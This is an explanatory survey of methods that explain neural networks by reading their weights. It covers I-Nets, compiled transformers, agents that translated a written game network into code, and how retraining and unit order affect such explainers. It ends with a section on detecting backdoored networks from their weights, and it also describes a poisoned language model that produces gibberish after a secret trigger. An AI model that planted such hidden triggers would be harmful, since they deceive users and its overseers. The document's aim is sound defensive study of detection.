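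Bartelt and colleagues also tested Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are each yes or no. For a function of n variables, the I-Net has 2ⁿ outputs, one for each combination of inputs. An output above 0.5 means the function's answer for that combination is yes. If the function is "exactly one of the two inputs is yes", the correct outputs for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means yes. A simple rule then converts these answers into a logical formula.

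| 2020 I-Net | 4 variables | 5 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Boolean accuracy of random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average error on cubic polynomials | 2.43 | 3.47 | 4.91 |
| Average error of random coefficients | 14.94 | 16.55 | 18.97 |

An accuracy of 0.88 with six variables means that a typical formula is wrong for about 8 of the 64 combinations of inputs. Memorization could have helped with four variables, because there are only 65,536 possible functions and the training set contained more than half of them. It can't explain the result for six variables, because there are about 18 billion billion possible functions.

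The I-Nets recovered the intended functions more accurately than the target networks had learned them. Bartelt and colleagues saved the targets' weights at different stages of training and trained a separate I-Net for each stage. The I-Nets were more accurate at every stage, by the widest margin early on, when the targets had learned little. For polynomials, training on 100 networks was enough for an I-Net to match the targets' accuracy.

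This is possible because the I-Net learns from examples that all come from one family of functions, so it gives answers from that family. The targets lack this information. Similarly, someone who knows that noisy measurements come from a straight line can draw a line that is more accurate than the individual measurements. Bartelt and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and note that an I-Net can only be as good as the guess about which family the function belongs to.

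But an explanation that is more accurate than the network can't describe it faithfully. Suppose a target network gives the intended answer for 14 of the 16 combinations of four inputs, and the I-Net's formula gives it for all 16. The formula's accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is 87.5%, because it disagrees with the network on the two combinations that the network got wrong, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to know about. If a bank's network has learned a rule that nobody intended, the 2020 loss rewards the I-Net for leaving that rule out.

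The 2020 loss also encourages explanations that are misleadingly stable. If a bank trains two networks with different seeds to learn the same function, the loss treats the same formula as correct for both, even if one network learned the function badly. An I-Net that minimised this loss perfectly would give the same formula after every retraining, including when the training failed. Bartelt and colleagues explicitly aim to find the function that a network "was supposed to learn". That could help someone who has lost a network's training records, but it describes the training task rather than what the network learned.

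### What the network has learned

The 2022 loss removes this problem in principle, because it compares the explanation only with the target's outputs. It also doesn't need a correct formula for each training network. The I-Net produces a polynomial, and the training program runs the polynomial and the target on the same 500 inputs and uses the gap between their outputs to adjust the I-Net. The order of the polynomial's terms doesn't matter, because it doesn't change the polynomial's values.

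In practice, the two losses may lead to similar explainers. The 2022 targets also learned from random polynomials, and in the one case that Marton and colleagues plot, the network's curve completely overlaps the polynomial it was trained on. If most targets learn their polynomials this well, f and g* are almost equal throughout the training set, and an I-Net can score well by predicting g*. The two losses favor different formulas only for targets that learned something other than their polynomial.

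The 2022 paper comes closest to testing this when it uses targets trained on noisy data. The I-Net's error stayed about the same at all the noise levels tested, but a target network that averages out the noise will still learn something close to the original polynomial. A stronger test would use targets that had learned a wrong function, for example because some of their training examples followed a different rule, and check whether the I-Net's formula contained the mistake.

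The 2022 I-Net's main advantage was speed. It explained a network in about 0.003 seconds, while symbolic regression, which evolves a formula through many rounds of random changes and selection, took about 160 seconds. But symbolic regression had better average fidelity on the 100 test networks of each size, especially with 5 and 10 features, and the difference was small with 15. The I-Net's errors also varied much more from network to network. It sometimes beat symbolic regression, but for some networks its formula was badly wrong.

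A user can quickly catch a bad formula by running it and the network on the same inputs, so it would make sense to try the I-Net first and use symbolic regression whenever the check fails. The check needs realistic inputs, though, which someone without the training data may not have.

The 0.003 seconds also exclude preparation time. If training each small network took ten seconds (an invented figure), training 45,000 of them would take 450,000 seconds, enough time for about 2,800 symbolic regressions. Training the I-Net itself would take more time. An I-Net therefore suits someone who has thousands of networks of one architecture to explain, or who needs each explanation immediately.

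A formula can have low error even if its terms are not meaningful. For one network with a single input, the I-Net gave 3.1812x⁴ − 3.1752x³ − 0.0694, with an average error of 0.022. Symbolic regression gave −0.506x, with an error of 0.057. The I-Net's formula fits the curve better, but x³ and the quadratic in the earlier example were just as close and shared no terms. At this level of error, an I-Net could switch between two such formulas after retraining with hardly any change in its loss.

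A formula with more terms does not always fit better. For one network with 15 features, the I-Net produced a 15-term formula with an average error of 0.197, while symbolic regression produced a three-term formula with an average error of 0.150.

### Encoding a decision tree

Polynomials are a poor way to describe a decision such as whether to grant a loan. Marton and colleagues replaced them with decision trees in their 2024 I-Net. Each inner node compares one feature with a threshold and sends the case left or right. Each leaf gives the probability of one of two classes.

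A complete tree of depth d has 2ᵈ − 1 inner nodes and 2ᵈ leaves. For every inner node, the I-Net uses a softmax to choose one of the n features. It also outputs a threshold for each feature, and the tree uses the one for the chosen feature. A single shared threshold would be harder to learn, because 0.7 may be a sensible cut-off for one feature and meaningless for another. The tree takes 2n(2ᵈ − 1) + 2ᵈ outputs, which is 330 for the 23 features of the credit card data and a depth of three.

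The thresholds must lie between 0 and 1 because all the features are scaled to that range. The usual way to keep an output in this range is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), but it pushed the I-Net's thresholds towards 0.5, so Marton and colleagues used a steeper version, 1/(1 + e⁻³ˣ). When x is 1, the ordinary function gives 0.73 and the steeper one gives 0.95.

The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If r(x) is the network's output rounded to 0 or 1, and g(x) is the tree's probability for class 1, the loss for one target is

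−(1/M) Σⱼ [ r(xⱼ) log g(xⱼ) + (1 − r(xⱼ)) log(1 − g(xⱼ)) ].

The formula printed in the 2024 paper lacks the minus sign needed to minimise it. Rounding discards the network's confidence. If retraining moves a client's predicted risk from 0.51 to 0.99, the loss stays the same, but a move from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the correct answer. This I-Net learns to match a network's decisions, so a bank that sets interest rates according to predicted risk would need a different loss.

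### More realistic training data

The 2022 procedure gives poor results for trees. It would label uniformly distributed inputs with random trees and train the target networks on those labels, but real data are rarely uniform. Marton and colleagues therefore trained the target networks on different data. For each feature, they picked one of five types of distribution at random, then drew values from two versions of it with different parameters. They labelled half the cases as class 0 and half as class 1, and discarded datasets whose classes a straight line or flat plane could separate. In the preprint, they report that 9,000 networks trained on such data were enough for the I-Net.

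No simple tree generated these datasets, so the I-Net has to learn from each target network's outputs. The loss is computed on the data used to train that target, so the I-Net learns to concentrate on the regions where those data lie, although it receives only the weights when it explains a new network.

The test used networks trained on eight real datasets, mostly from banking and medicine. For comparison, Marton and colleagues fitted trees to each network's outputs for 10,000 randomly generated inputs, as in the credit card example. The I-Net's trees had a mean fidelity of 86.19%, while the fitted trees reached 73.20% with the best of three ways of generating the inputs. The fitted trees did better on the medical insurance and heart disease datasets. An I-Net trained on the older type of synthetic data reached a mean fidelity of only 50.66%.

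### What a constant prediction would have scored

Marton and colleagues do not report the fidelity of a constant tree, which gives every case the same class, but their results allow an estimate. A constant tree's fidelity is the share of test cases for which the network predicts the tree's class, so the fidelities of the two possible constant trees add up to 100%. On the cervical cancer data, different methods scored 84.71% and 15.29%, so the better constant tree would have scored 84.71%. Six of the other datasets show similar patterns. For medical insurance, the estimate below comes from the balance of the classes in the data.

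| Dataset | I-Net | I-Net with older synthetic data | Tree fitted to random queries | Best constant (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 95.5 | 39.3 | 71.1 | 60.7 |
| Medical insurance | 82.7 | 72.9 | 88.1 | about 53 |
| Breast cancer (original) | 97.1 | 31.9 | 83.6 | 68.1 |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 80.4 | 28.6 | 56.4 | 71.4 |
| Heart disease | 73.3 | 60.0 | 74.7 | 60.0 |
| Cervical cancer | 84.7 | 84.7 | 65.4 | 84.7 |
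| House loans | 100.0 | 13.1 | 77.1 | 86.9 |
| Credit card default | 75.8 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 50.7 | 73.2 | about 70 |

On average, the I-Net's trees agree with the network about 16 percentage points more often than the best constant prediction does. This lead comes mainly from the Titanic, medical insurance and original breast cancer datasets. The I-Net has no lead on cervical cancer and leads by only one point on credit card default. Some of the test sets are very small. For heart disease, the tree agreed with the network on 22 of 30 patients, while a constant would have agreed on 18.

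The best query-based method did only slightly better than the constant prediction on average, and worse on four of the eight datasets. The I-Net trained on the older synthetic data did worse still. On seven datasets, its score is exactly what always predicting the same class would get, and on four of those, that class is the less common one. This I-Net had probably learned to produce trees that ignored their inputs.

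The best constant is a demanding baseline, because someone without the data may not know which class is more common. Choosing at random between the two constants gives an average fidelity of 50%, almost the same as the I-Net with the older data. The current I-Net must therefore get useful information from the weights. It was trained only once, so these figures do not show how much its trees would vary with retraining.

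Overall fidelity can also hide a useful rule. In the credit card tree, the first split separates clients whose last payment was at least three months late, and the tree predicts "Default" for them. The other splits change the probabilities but not the predicted class. Most clients did not default, but 71% of those with such late payments did. The rule hardly raises the tree's fidelity because it applies to few clients. Reporting fidelity separately for each class the network predicts would make such a rule easier to see.

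Soft decision trees matched the networks more closely. Each node in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the features and uses it to set the probability of going right. The I-Net's soft trees had a mean fidelity of 92.10%, against 82.82% for the best query-based method and 86.40% with the older synthetic data. But for the credit card network, each node contains 23 weights and a constant. A soft tree of depth three has seven such nodes, so a reader would have to make sense of 168 numbers, not counting those in the leaves.

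### Recovering source code from compiled transformers

A program can describe the steps of a computation as well as its result, but networks whose programs are known are hard to find. Thurnherr and Riesen used Tracr, which solves this by compiling RASP programs into transformers that carry out exactly the code they came from.

Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, generated about 900,000 random programs, compiled them and trained a network to recover the code from the weights. The network had the architecture of the largest of three GPT-2 models Baker tried, with 774 million parameters. It read the weights in blocks of up to 512 numbers and wrote each line of code as five tokens: an operation, up to three arguments and a name for the result. A short program in this form is

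Select, equals, tokens, tokens, v1

SelectorWidth, v1, –, –, v2

The Select line marks every pair of matching symbols in the input. The SelectorWidth line counts the marks for each symbol, which gives the number of times each symbol occurs.

The lines of a program can often be reordered without changing what the program does. Fifteen lines that do not depend on each other can be written in more than a trillion orders. Baker therefore put every program into one standard order, sorted by how many steps each line depends on, with ties broken alphabetically. This makes training manageable, but it exaggerates some errors. If the explainer leaves out one line, all the later lines move up and may count as wrong.

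Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. They are mostly zeros, and each variable has its own place in the numbers that pass between layers. Baker made two other kinds of transformer to narrow the gap. In the compressed kind, a trained matrix squeezes the variables into half the space, so they overlap. In the kind Baker calls "natural", all the weights start with random values, and training adjusts them until each block imitates the matching block of a compiled transformer.

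| Weights | Networks in dataset | Tokens correct | Programs with over 90% of tokens correct | Whole programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained to imitate a compiled network | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A token accuracy of 73% sounds much better than it is. A 15-line program has 75 tokens. If errors were independent, the explainer would need a token accuracy of 99.1% to recover half of such programs completely. Some tokens, such as the dashes that fill unused places, are also easy to guess without looking at the weights. Comparing the 73% with the score of an explainer given shuffled weights would show how much of it came from reading the network's weights.

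Some of the errors occur because the compiler can merge two successive Map steps, which apply a simple calculation to each value, into one layer. The explainer then often reported a single step. This loses information about the source code, but a program with one merged step could still compute the right function. Thurnherr and Riesen's explainer wrote more functionally correct programs than exact copies, so counting only exact copies would miss some correct programs. Their results and Baker's are not directly comparable because the two studies used different programs.

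The drop from 73% to 60% suggests that trained weights are harder to read, but it doesn't measure how much harder, because the datasets also became smaller from one row to the next and Baker used a smaller explainer for the last two. Training also means that the learned function can again differ from the intended one. Baker accepted imitations that matched at least 90% of the original's outputs and had low training loss. An explainer trained to write the original code for such a network may therefore describe a program that the network doesn't follow exactly.

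### A network that agents translated into Python

In November 2026, language-model agents recovered complete programs from a different kind of network (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). The network has 20,486 weights and plays a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air and break bricks. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the weights directly in a single reply after reading a description of the game and its code, and the network was never trained.

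The researchers then gave the weights to two agents, one based on Astra and one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both agents also had the game's rules and source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights, but the researchers told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Working separately, each agent wrote a Python program in about four to six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and had the same average score, 502.9, over 1,000 games.

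The agents also agreed on how the network works. Two hidden units track the direction of the ball, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The next layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither agent found any connection to the bricks, which the network does not use. Their account matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights.

The agents' knowledge of Breakout can't account for the whole result, though it could have helped them guess a sensible strategy. Even when the researchers told them nothing about the game, the agents wrote programs that matched the network in every board situation. They also translated three other written networks, with average scores of 336, 14 and 1. The programs matched these networks in every tested state, including the networks' mistakes. An explainer that described how to play Breakout, just as the 2020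 I-Net described the intended function, would have failed on the network that scored 1.

The evidence comes from a three-day project on small networks. The agents were told not to run the network, but no technical barrier prevented it. Another agent later checked the records and found no violation. The agents may also have had an advantage because language models from the same families had written the networks.

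### Why written weights are easier to read

About 4% of the weights in Astra's network are non-zero, so a reader has to follow only a few connections to understand a unit. The median size of these non-zero weights is 10. In a Breakout network trained in the usual way by trial and error, nearly all the weights are non-zero, and their median size is 0.08.

The large weights also make the units behave like switches. For example, a unit might have two inputs that are either 0 or 1, a weight of 1,000 on each, and a constant of −1,500, with negative results replaced by zero. It outputs 500 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so the word "and" describes it. If a unit adds up hundreds of inputs with weights around 0.08, no single input decides the result, and there may be no short phrase for what the unit detects.

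Goworek and colleagues found a difference of this kind even between written networks. The deciding units in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, so the Python programs match it even on boards that can't occur in a game. The equivalent units in Opus 5.5's network have weights of about 3, and simple rules reproduce them exactly only on boards that can occur. The two networks follow similar plans but are wired differently, so a description of the plan could stay much the same even though a description of individual units would change.

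A trained network need not follow a plan that a person could write down, and some tasks may have no short program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and a trained network with the same architecture reached 96.7%. The trained network has learned something that Astra could not express as a program, so translating it into one is likely to be much harder.

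Astra's attempts to read trained game networks were less successful. The researchers trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights without any tools. In a game where the player hits moles that pop out of holes, it correctly found the nine holes in all three runs. An earlier version of the network had learned to use only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so its answer came from the weights and not just from knowledge of the usual game. But it incorrectly reported that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. The agents that translated the written network had Python, which may explain part of the difference.

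The positions were also the easiest to find. An input that is never active during training keeps its small starting weights, so a plot of the first-layer weight sizes shows where objects appeared. Working out what each action does requires following the computation through the later layers.

Small changes were harder to detect than large ones. Astra had to identify which of two small language models was poisoned to produce gibberish after a secret trigger. It was right in all ten runs when the poisoned model was trained separately from the start, but in only seven of ten when that model was a copy of the clean one trained slightly further. It never found the trigger, so its answers were more like those of networks trained only to detect such backdoors than like a program.

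Programs can also be extracted without training an explainer. Baker considered writing fixed rules to reverse the compiler, but such rules would work only on compiled weights. For a trained transformer, an algorithm can write out all the network's operations as one very long program, then delete parts as long as the outputs stay nearly the same. The algorithm has to start again for every target, so it is slower than an I-Net, but it checks each deletion against the target's own behaviour, whereas an I-Net produces its explanation without ever running the target. If no short program fits, the algorithm leaves a long one, while an I-Net always returns a formula or tree of the size it was built to produce.

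## What retraining does to explainers that read weights

An I-Net receives a network as a list of numbers, and retraining changes almost every number on the list. Some of these changes don't affect any of the network's outputs, and an explainer that reads weights has to learn to ignore them. How well it does so depends on the networks it trained on, especially on whether they all started from the same random weights.

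### Reordering and rescaling

The absolute-value network from the first section computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Swapping its two units, which turns network A into network B, changes the weights but not the function. This is permutation symmetry. For a layer with incoming weights W₁, constants b₁ and outgoing weights W₂,

W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x + Pb₁),

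where σ is the cut-off applied to each unit and P is any matrix that reorders the units.

In the 2022 I-Net study of polynomials, the target networks with five input features had 25 hidden units. The hidden units of each network could be reordered in 25! ways, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵, without changing the function it computed. The I-Net trained on 45,000 networks, which would have covered a negligible fraction of these orderings even if they had all computed the same function.

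ReLU units have a scaling symmetry because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, so each unit has infinitely many equivalent settings. Units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, lack this symmetry, but flipping the signs of a unit's constant and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

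Training treats reordering and rescaling differently. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) shows that the permutation rule also holds for the weight updates, so two networks that start as reordered copies and train on the same examples in the same sequence end as reordered copies. Most training programs draw every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, which makes all orderings of a given solution equally likely. Even if two training runs with different seeds found exactly the same solution, they would almost certainly list its 25 units in different orders.

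Rescaled copies don't stay equivalent under ordinary gradient descent. If one copy has w twice as large and v half as large, its gradient for w is half as large, but w would need to move twice as far for the copies to stay equivalent. When only the seed changes, the starting weights have roughly the same scale as before, so reordering is likely to be a bigger problem than rescaling. Rescaling matters more if the bank also changes the initialization method or another training setting.

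### What the I-Net studies held fixed

Bartelt and colleagues ran their 2020 experiments once, with one fixed seed, partly to make the target networks for different functions comparable. This suggests that all the targets, and therefore the test networks, began with the same weights. Their targets for cubic polynomials in four variables had 175 hidden units, and each unit would have started with the same weights as its counterpart in every other network. This may help to explain why an I-Net could learn from as few as 100 networks. A shared start would also mean that the results do not show how the I-Net would handle a network that began with different weights.

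Marton and colleagues also ran their 2022 experiments only once, with an arbitrarily chosen seed. Networks all start with the same weights if the program resets the seed before creating each one, but with different weights if it sets the seed only at the beginning. In either case, a single run can't show how much the results depend on the seed.

The 2024 paper on decision trees reports the I-Net's fidelity as a mean over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.00 on all eight datasets. This shows only that the I-Net is deterministic. Marton and colleagues changed only the random inputs used to query the network, and the I-Net doesn't use those inputs, so it received the same weights and produced the same tree in every trial. The methods that fit a tree to the network's answers do use them, and have standard deviations of up to 39 percentage points, but this difference doesn't show that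 the I-Net is more stable when the weights change.

None of the three papers reports retraining a target on the same data with a new seed and comparing the two explanations. The 2022 test with noisy training data comes closest, but it compares average errors rather than formulas. Fidelity doesn't determine how much the two explanations differ. Suppose a bank retrains its network, the old and new networks agree on 95% of clients, and each I-Net tree matches its own network on 86%. The trees might agree on every client, or they might disagree on as many as 33% (14% + 5% + 14%).

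A bank could test the I-Net without training anything. It would randomly reorder the hidden units of one target network a hundred times and give each copy to the I-Net. The copies all compute the same function, so any difference between the resulting trees comes from the I-Net. The 2024 I-Net reads the weights as one flat list and has no built-in way to recognise reordered copies. Marton and colleagues list a better input representation as future work.

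### How a shared seed creates a shortcut

The best direct evidence comes from model zoos, large collections of networks trained under controlled conditions. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, trained about 50,000 image classifiers, most with 2,000 to 11,000 parameters. For each of several image datasets, they built two zoos with the same combinations of training settings and ten networks per combination. In one zoo, the ten networks always used seeds 1 to 10. In the other, the seeds were random, so two networks were very unlikely to share one.

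They then trained linear models to predict facts about each network from its weights. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version read the raw weights. The other read summary statistics for each layer, which describe how the values of its weights are spread. The results for classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) were:

| Property predicted | Raw weights, fixed seeds | Raw weights, varied seeds | Layer statistics, fixed seeds | Layer statistics, varied seeds |
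|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization method (% correct) | 94.3 | 42.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| Activation function (% correct) | 81.2 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| Network's accuracy (R², %) | 66.5 | −11.2 | 70.1 | 69.4 |

The initialization method is the rule for drawing the starting weights, and the activation function is the cut-off or curve that each unit applies. Each had four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. An R² of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than always predicting the average.

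The other datasets show the same pattern. Averaged over all eight pairs of zoos, the accuracy of predicting the initialization method from raw weights falls from 87% with fixed seeds to 42% with varied ones. With layer statistics, it goes from 75% to 74%.

With ten seeds and four initialization methods, the networks in a fixed-seed zoo have only 40 possible starting points, and the test networks share these with the training networks. Training does not move the weights far enough to hide where they began, so the linear model can learn to recognise the starting points without learning what distinguishes one initialization method from another. When Schürholt and colleagues plotted the weights in two dimensions, the fixed-seed networks formed visible clusters by initialization method, but the varied-seed networks did not.

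Part of the drop comes from using a linear model. If two initialization methods draw weights with an average of zero and differ only in spread, a weighted sum of the raw weights has the same average under both. An I-Net can compute the spread, which a linear model can't, so an I-Net trained on varied seeds might do considerably better than 42%.

Zoos that vary only the seed can give better results. For MNIST networks trained from 1,000 seeds with the same training settings, a linear model predicted accuracy from raw weights with an R² of 92.3%. These zoos include copies saved throughout training, and the weights of all the networks probably drift in similar ways as they learn, which a linear model can detect. But for the larger networks trained on STL-10, another image dataset, R² was −112%.

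Layer statistics carry over to new seeds because reordering a layer's units doesn't change the set of weights in it. But they discard the information needed to write a formula. Compare

ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In both networks, the first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the second has weights 1 and 2, so all their layer statistics are identical. At x = 3, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 6. An explainer that used only these statistics would be stable under retraining, but it could not distinguish the two functions.

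### Training on varied seeds

The simplest fix is to give every training network its own seed. This removes the shortcut and tests the explainer under the conditions that retraining creates. In the zoo experiments, sharing seeds was a bigger danger than repeating the same settings with several seeds. Some researchers had argued against such repeats because very similar networks could end up in both the training and test sets and inflate the results.

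Varied seeds make the task harder. In 2021, Schürholt and colleagues trained an encoder network to compress weights into a shorter list of numbers and a decoder network to rebuild the weights from that list. They compared zoos of MNIST networks that had one network for each combination of settings. The R² for rebuilding test networks was 72.9% with a fixed seed and 37.2% with random seeds. With random seeds, the R² on the training networks was still 80.0%, so the encoder and decoder had learned a lot about those networks that did not apply to new ones.

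Training on more networks can help. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) trains a transformer to read the weights of small networks that process strings of letters and tell which of two rules each network has learned. Half of the networks accept any string made only of the letter a, and the other half accept only those with an even number of a's. The transformer's mean squared error was 0.72 after 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000. It needed no special treatment of unit order, but it took more than 100,000 networks to distinguish two simple rules, so choosing among thousands of possible trees could take many more.

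### Adding reordered copies

The training program can also create examples by copying a finished network, shuffling the copy's hidden units together with their connections, and adding it to the training set with the same correct answer. This takes much less computation than training another network, though the explainer has more examples to process.

Schürholt and colleagues tested this on 1,000 tiny networks that recognise four shapes from the game Tetris and differ only in their seeds. Training on reordered copies raised the R² for rebuilding the weights of unseen networks from 49.2% to 72.9%. Blanking out random stretches of the weights during training raised it further, to 84.1%. Without the reordered copies, performance on the test networks broke down after a few passes through the training data.

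The hidden units in these networks had unusually few possible orderings. The networks had 100 parameters, sixteen inputs and four outputs, which fits a hidden layer of five units without bias terms. Five units have 120 orderings, and the study used 120 reorderings, so the encoder may have trained on every possible one. With 25 units, 120 reorderings would cover about one ordering in 10²³, and the explainer would have to learn from a tiny sample that the order of the units doesn't matter.

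Atkinson's main experiment suggests that this can work for larger networks. Atkinson took SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters, reset about 400,000 of them in the last layers to random values, and retrained the network to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. After doing this 60,000 times, Atkinson trained a transformer with 400 million parameters to name the object from the retrained weights. The correct object was among the transformer's top ten guesses for 47% of the test networks. With up to 400 reordered copies of each network, this rose to 86.2%, and the first guess was right 71.3% of the time. Random guessing would include the correct object in the top ten 1% of the time and get the first guess right 0.1% of the time.

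The earlier layers were the same in all 60,000 networks, so the retrained layers always received the same features in the same order. If a bank trains its whole network from scratch, the features and their order aren't fixed, so the explainer's task would be harder.

The transformer performed much worse when the task changed slightly. Atkinson trained some networks to recognise two kinds of object instead of one. The transformer's top ten guesses included at least one of the two 56.0% of the time, but both only 8.1% of the time. It had learned to handle networks trained from new seeds, but did much less well on a kind of network missing from its training set. An explainer for a bank needs to handle both, because a retrained network may have learned something new.

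Atkinson also tested whether the transformer's answers depend on what a network computes, by moving units to new positions without moving their connections to match. This scrambles the network's behaviour but leaves the layer statistics unchanged. A transformer that relied only on statistics would give the same answers as before, and one that responded only to behaviour would do no better than chance. The result was in between. After Atkinson scrambled one layer, the transformer still named the original object much more often than chance, but its accuracy fell further with each additional scrambled layer. It still gave the old answer for some networks that probably no longer recognised the object.

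Removing the shortcut can make an explainer score lower on a benchmark whose networks share a seed. On an older public zoo of MNIST networks that all used one seed, a linear model predicted the initialization method with 94.6% accuracy from raw weights and 80.6% from the codes produced by Schürholt and colleagues' encoder. They attribute the advantage of raw weights to the zoo's lack of variety. The encoder's codes were better for predicting the networks' accuracy, which is harder to guess from the starting point, with an R² of 94.9% against 74.7% for raw weights. Someone who chose between the two by their scores on the initialization method would probably pick the one that works less well when networks are retrained.

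### Aligning the units

Alignment puts every network's units into a standard order before the explainer reads them. One way is to match each unit of a new network to the unit with the most similar weights in a chosen reference network. For a layer of 25 units, this takes 625 comparisons. Standard algorithms can then find the matching with the smallest total distance without trying all 25! orderings. In a deep network, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the layers next to it, so the program has to alternate between layers and may not find the best overall match.

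Alignment works perfectly for exact copies with distinct units, but it can be unstable when two units are alike. Suppose the reference units have incoming weights of 1.0 and 1.2. A new network's units have incoming weights of 1.09 and 1.11, and outgoing weights of 3 and −3. Matching by incoming weights puts the 1.09 unit first. If retraining changes the incoming weights to 1.11 and 1.09, the order of the units reverses. The explainer's list of outgoing weights then changes from (3, −3) to (−3, 3), although neither outgoing weight changed and the function barely did. Matching by outgoing weights as well would prevent this swap, but other near-ties would remain.

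The twin-network experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that retrained networks may have no matching units, but an alignment program would still match every unit to something. None of the I-Net papers tried alignment, so its effect on the stability of their formulas and trees is unknown.

### Explainers that ignore unit order

An explainer can also have permutation symmetry built in, so that it gives reordered copies the same explanation without having to learn to. For networks like A to D in the first section, with incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, two sums are enough:

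s₊ = Σᵢ vᵢ · max(0, wᵢ) and s₋ = Σᵢ vᵢ · max(0, −wᵢ).

The network outputs s₊·x when x is positive and s₋·|x| when x is negative. The sums s₊ and s₋ are both 1 for networks A, B and C, while for D, s₊ is 1.1 and s₋ is 1. The explanation stays the same under reordering and rescaling, and it changes when the function changes. It succeeds where layer statistics fail because it keeps each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together.

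Nobody can work out such sums by hand for a large network, so researchers train a network to find useful ones. A simple version applies the same small network to each unit's weights and adds up the results, so the order of the units doesn't matter. Another network then turns the total into an explanation.

In a deep network, a hidden unit may connect on both sides to units that can also be in any order. Researchers therefore use equivariant layers, which apply the same parameters to every unit in equivalent positions, much as an image classifier applies the same filter at every position in a picture. If the target's units change places, the numbers a layer computes for them change places in the same way. After several such layers, a sum over the units removes the order.

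Graph networks do something similar by treating each unit as a point and each weight as a line between two points. In each round, every point adds up information from the points connected to it. The inputs and outputs need fixed labels, since swapping income and debt would change the function. Some graph networks also account for scaling symmetry.

Atkinson describes graph networks as elegant but slow and memory-intensive. Other equivariant designs are more efficient, but usually have to be carefully redesigned for each new target architecture. Reordered copies work with an ordinary transformer, which is one reason to try them first. For an I-Net that explains thousands of networks with the same architecture, designing equivariant layers once might be worth the effort.

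An explainer with a built-in symmetry is guaranteed to give the same explanation for copies of a network that differ only in the order of their neurons. It still needs testing on new seeds, because this guarantee doesn't extend to networks trained separately.

### Reading changes from a shared starting point

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 avoids the ordering problem by reading how fine-tuning changes a model. Fine-tuned copies of one language model start from the same weights, so their units begin in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to change that order. Networks in the fixed-seed zoos also share a start, but here relying on it is legitimate because every future target will start from the same model. The *LoRAcles*, which read adapters, work under this condition. The adapters still have their own symmetry, so *W2T* converts them to a standard form.

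The explainer is tied to one base model. If the developer replaces that model with a new version trained from scratch, the weight changes apply to different units, so there is no reason to expect an explainer trained on the old model's adapters to work on the new model's.

A bank could apply the same idea to a small credit network by saving one set of starting weights and using it for every retraining. The retrained networks would then be closer to the ones its I-Net trained on, though not identical. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny perturbations at the start of training could lead to separate solutions, and a change in the client data is likely to be a larger disturbance. The I-Net also may not work on another lender's network.

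### Detecting backdoors from weights

A backdoor makes a network misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, so ordinary tests rarely reveal it. The weights must contain the backdoor in some form, so detecting it is a natural task for meta-models, which are networks that take another network's parameters as input.

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model to detect backdoors from a network's weights, using about 4,000 clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 image classifiers. It was more than 99% accurate when the triggers in the test networks came from the same distribution as those in training. They report only "some success" on other kinds of trigger. An attacker can choose a kind of trigger that was absent from the training data, so performance on unfamiliar triggers matters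 more in practice than performance on familiar ones.

Even 99% may be too low for routine use. If the meta-model wrongly flags 1% of clean networks, a company that retrains its network every day would get three or four false alarms a year. Actual backdoors are probably much rarer, so most of the alarms would be false.

Simpler methods also find signs of backdoors. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked only at the last layer, where each class has its own set of weights. In backdoored networks, the weights for the attacker's target class often had a visibly different distribution from those for the other classes. The method needs no data or trained meta-model, and reordering the hidden units doesn't affect it because the distribution of each class's weights stays the same. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*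 (2024) trains a linear classifier on the weights of many models after preprocessing those weights in several steps. Linear models failed on raw weights in the varied-seed zoos, so the preprocessing may matter as much as the classifier.

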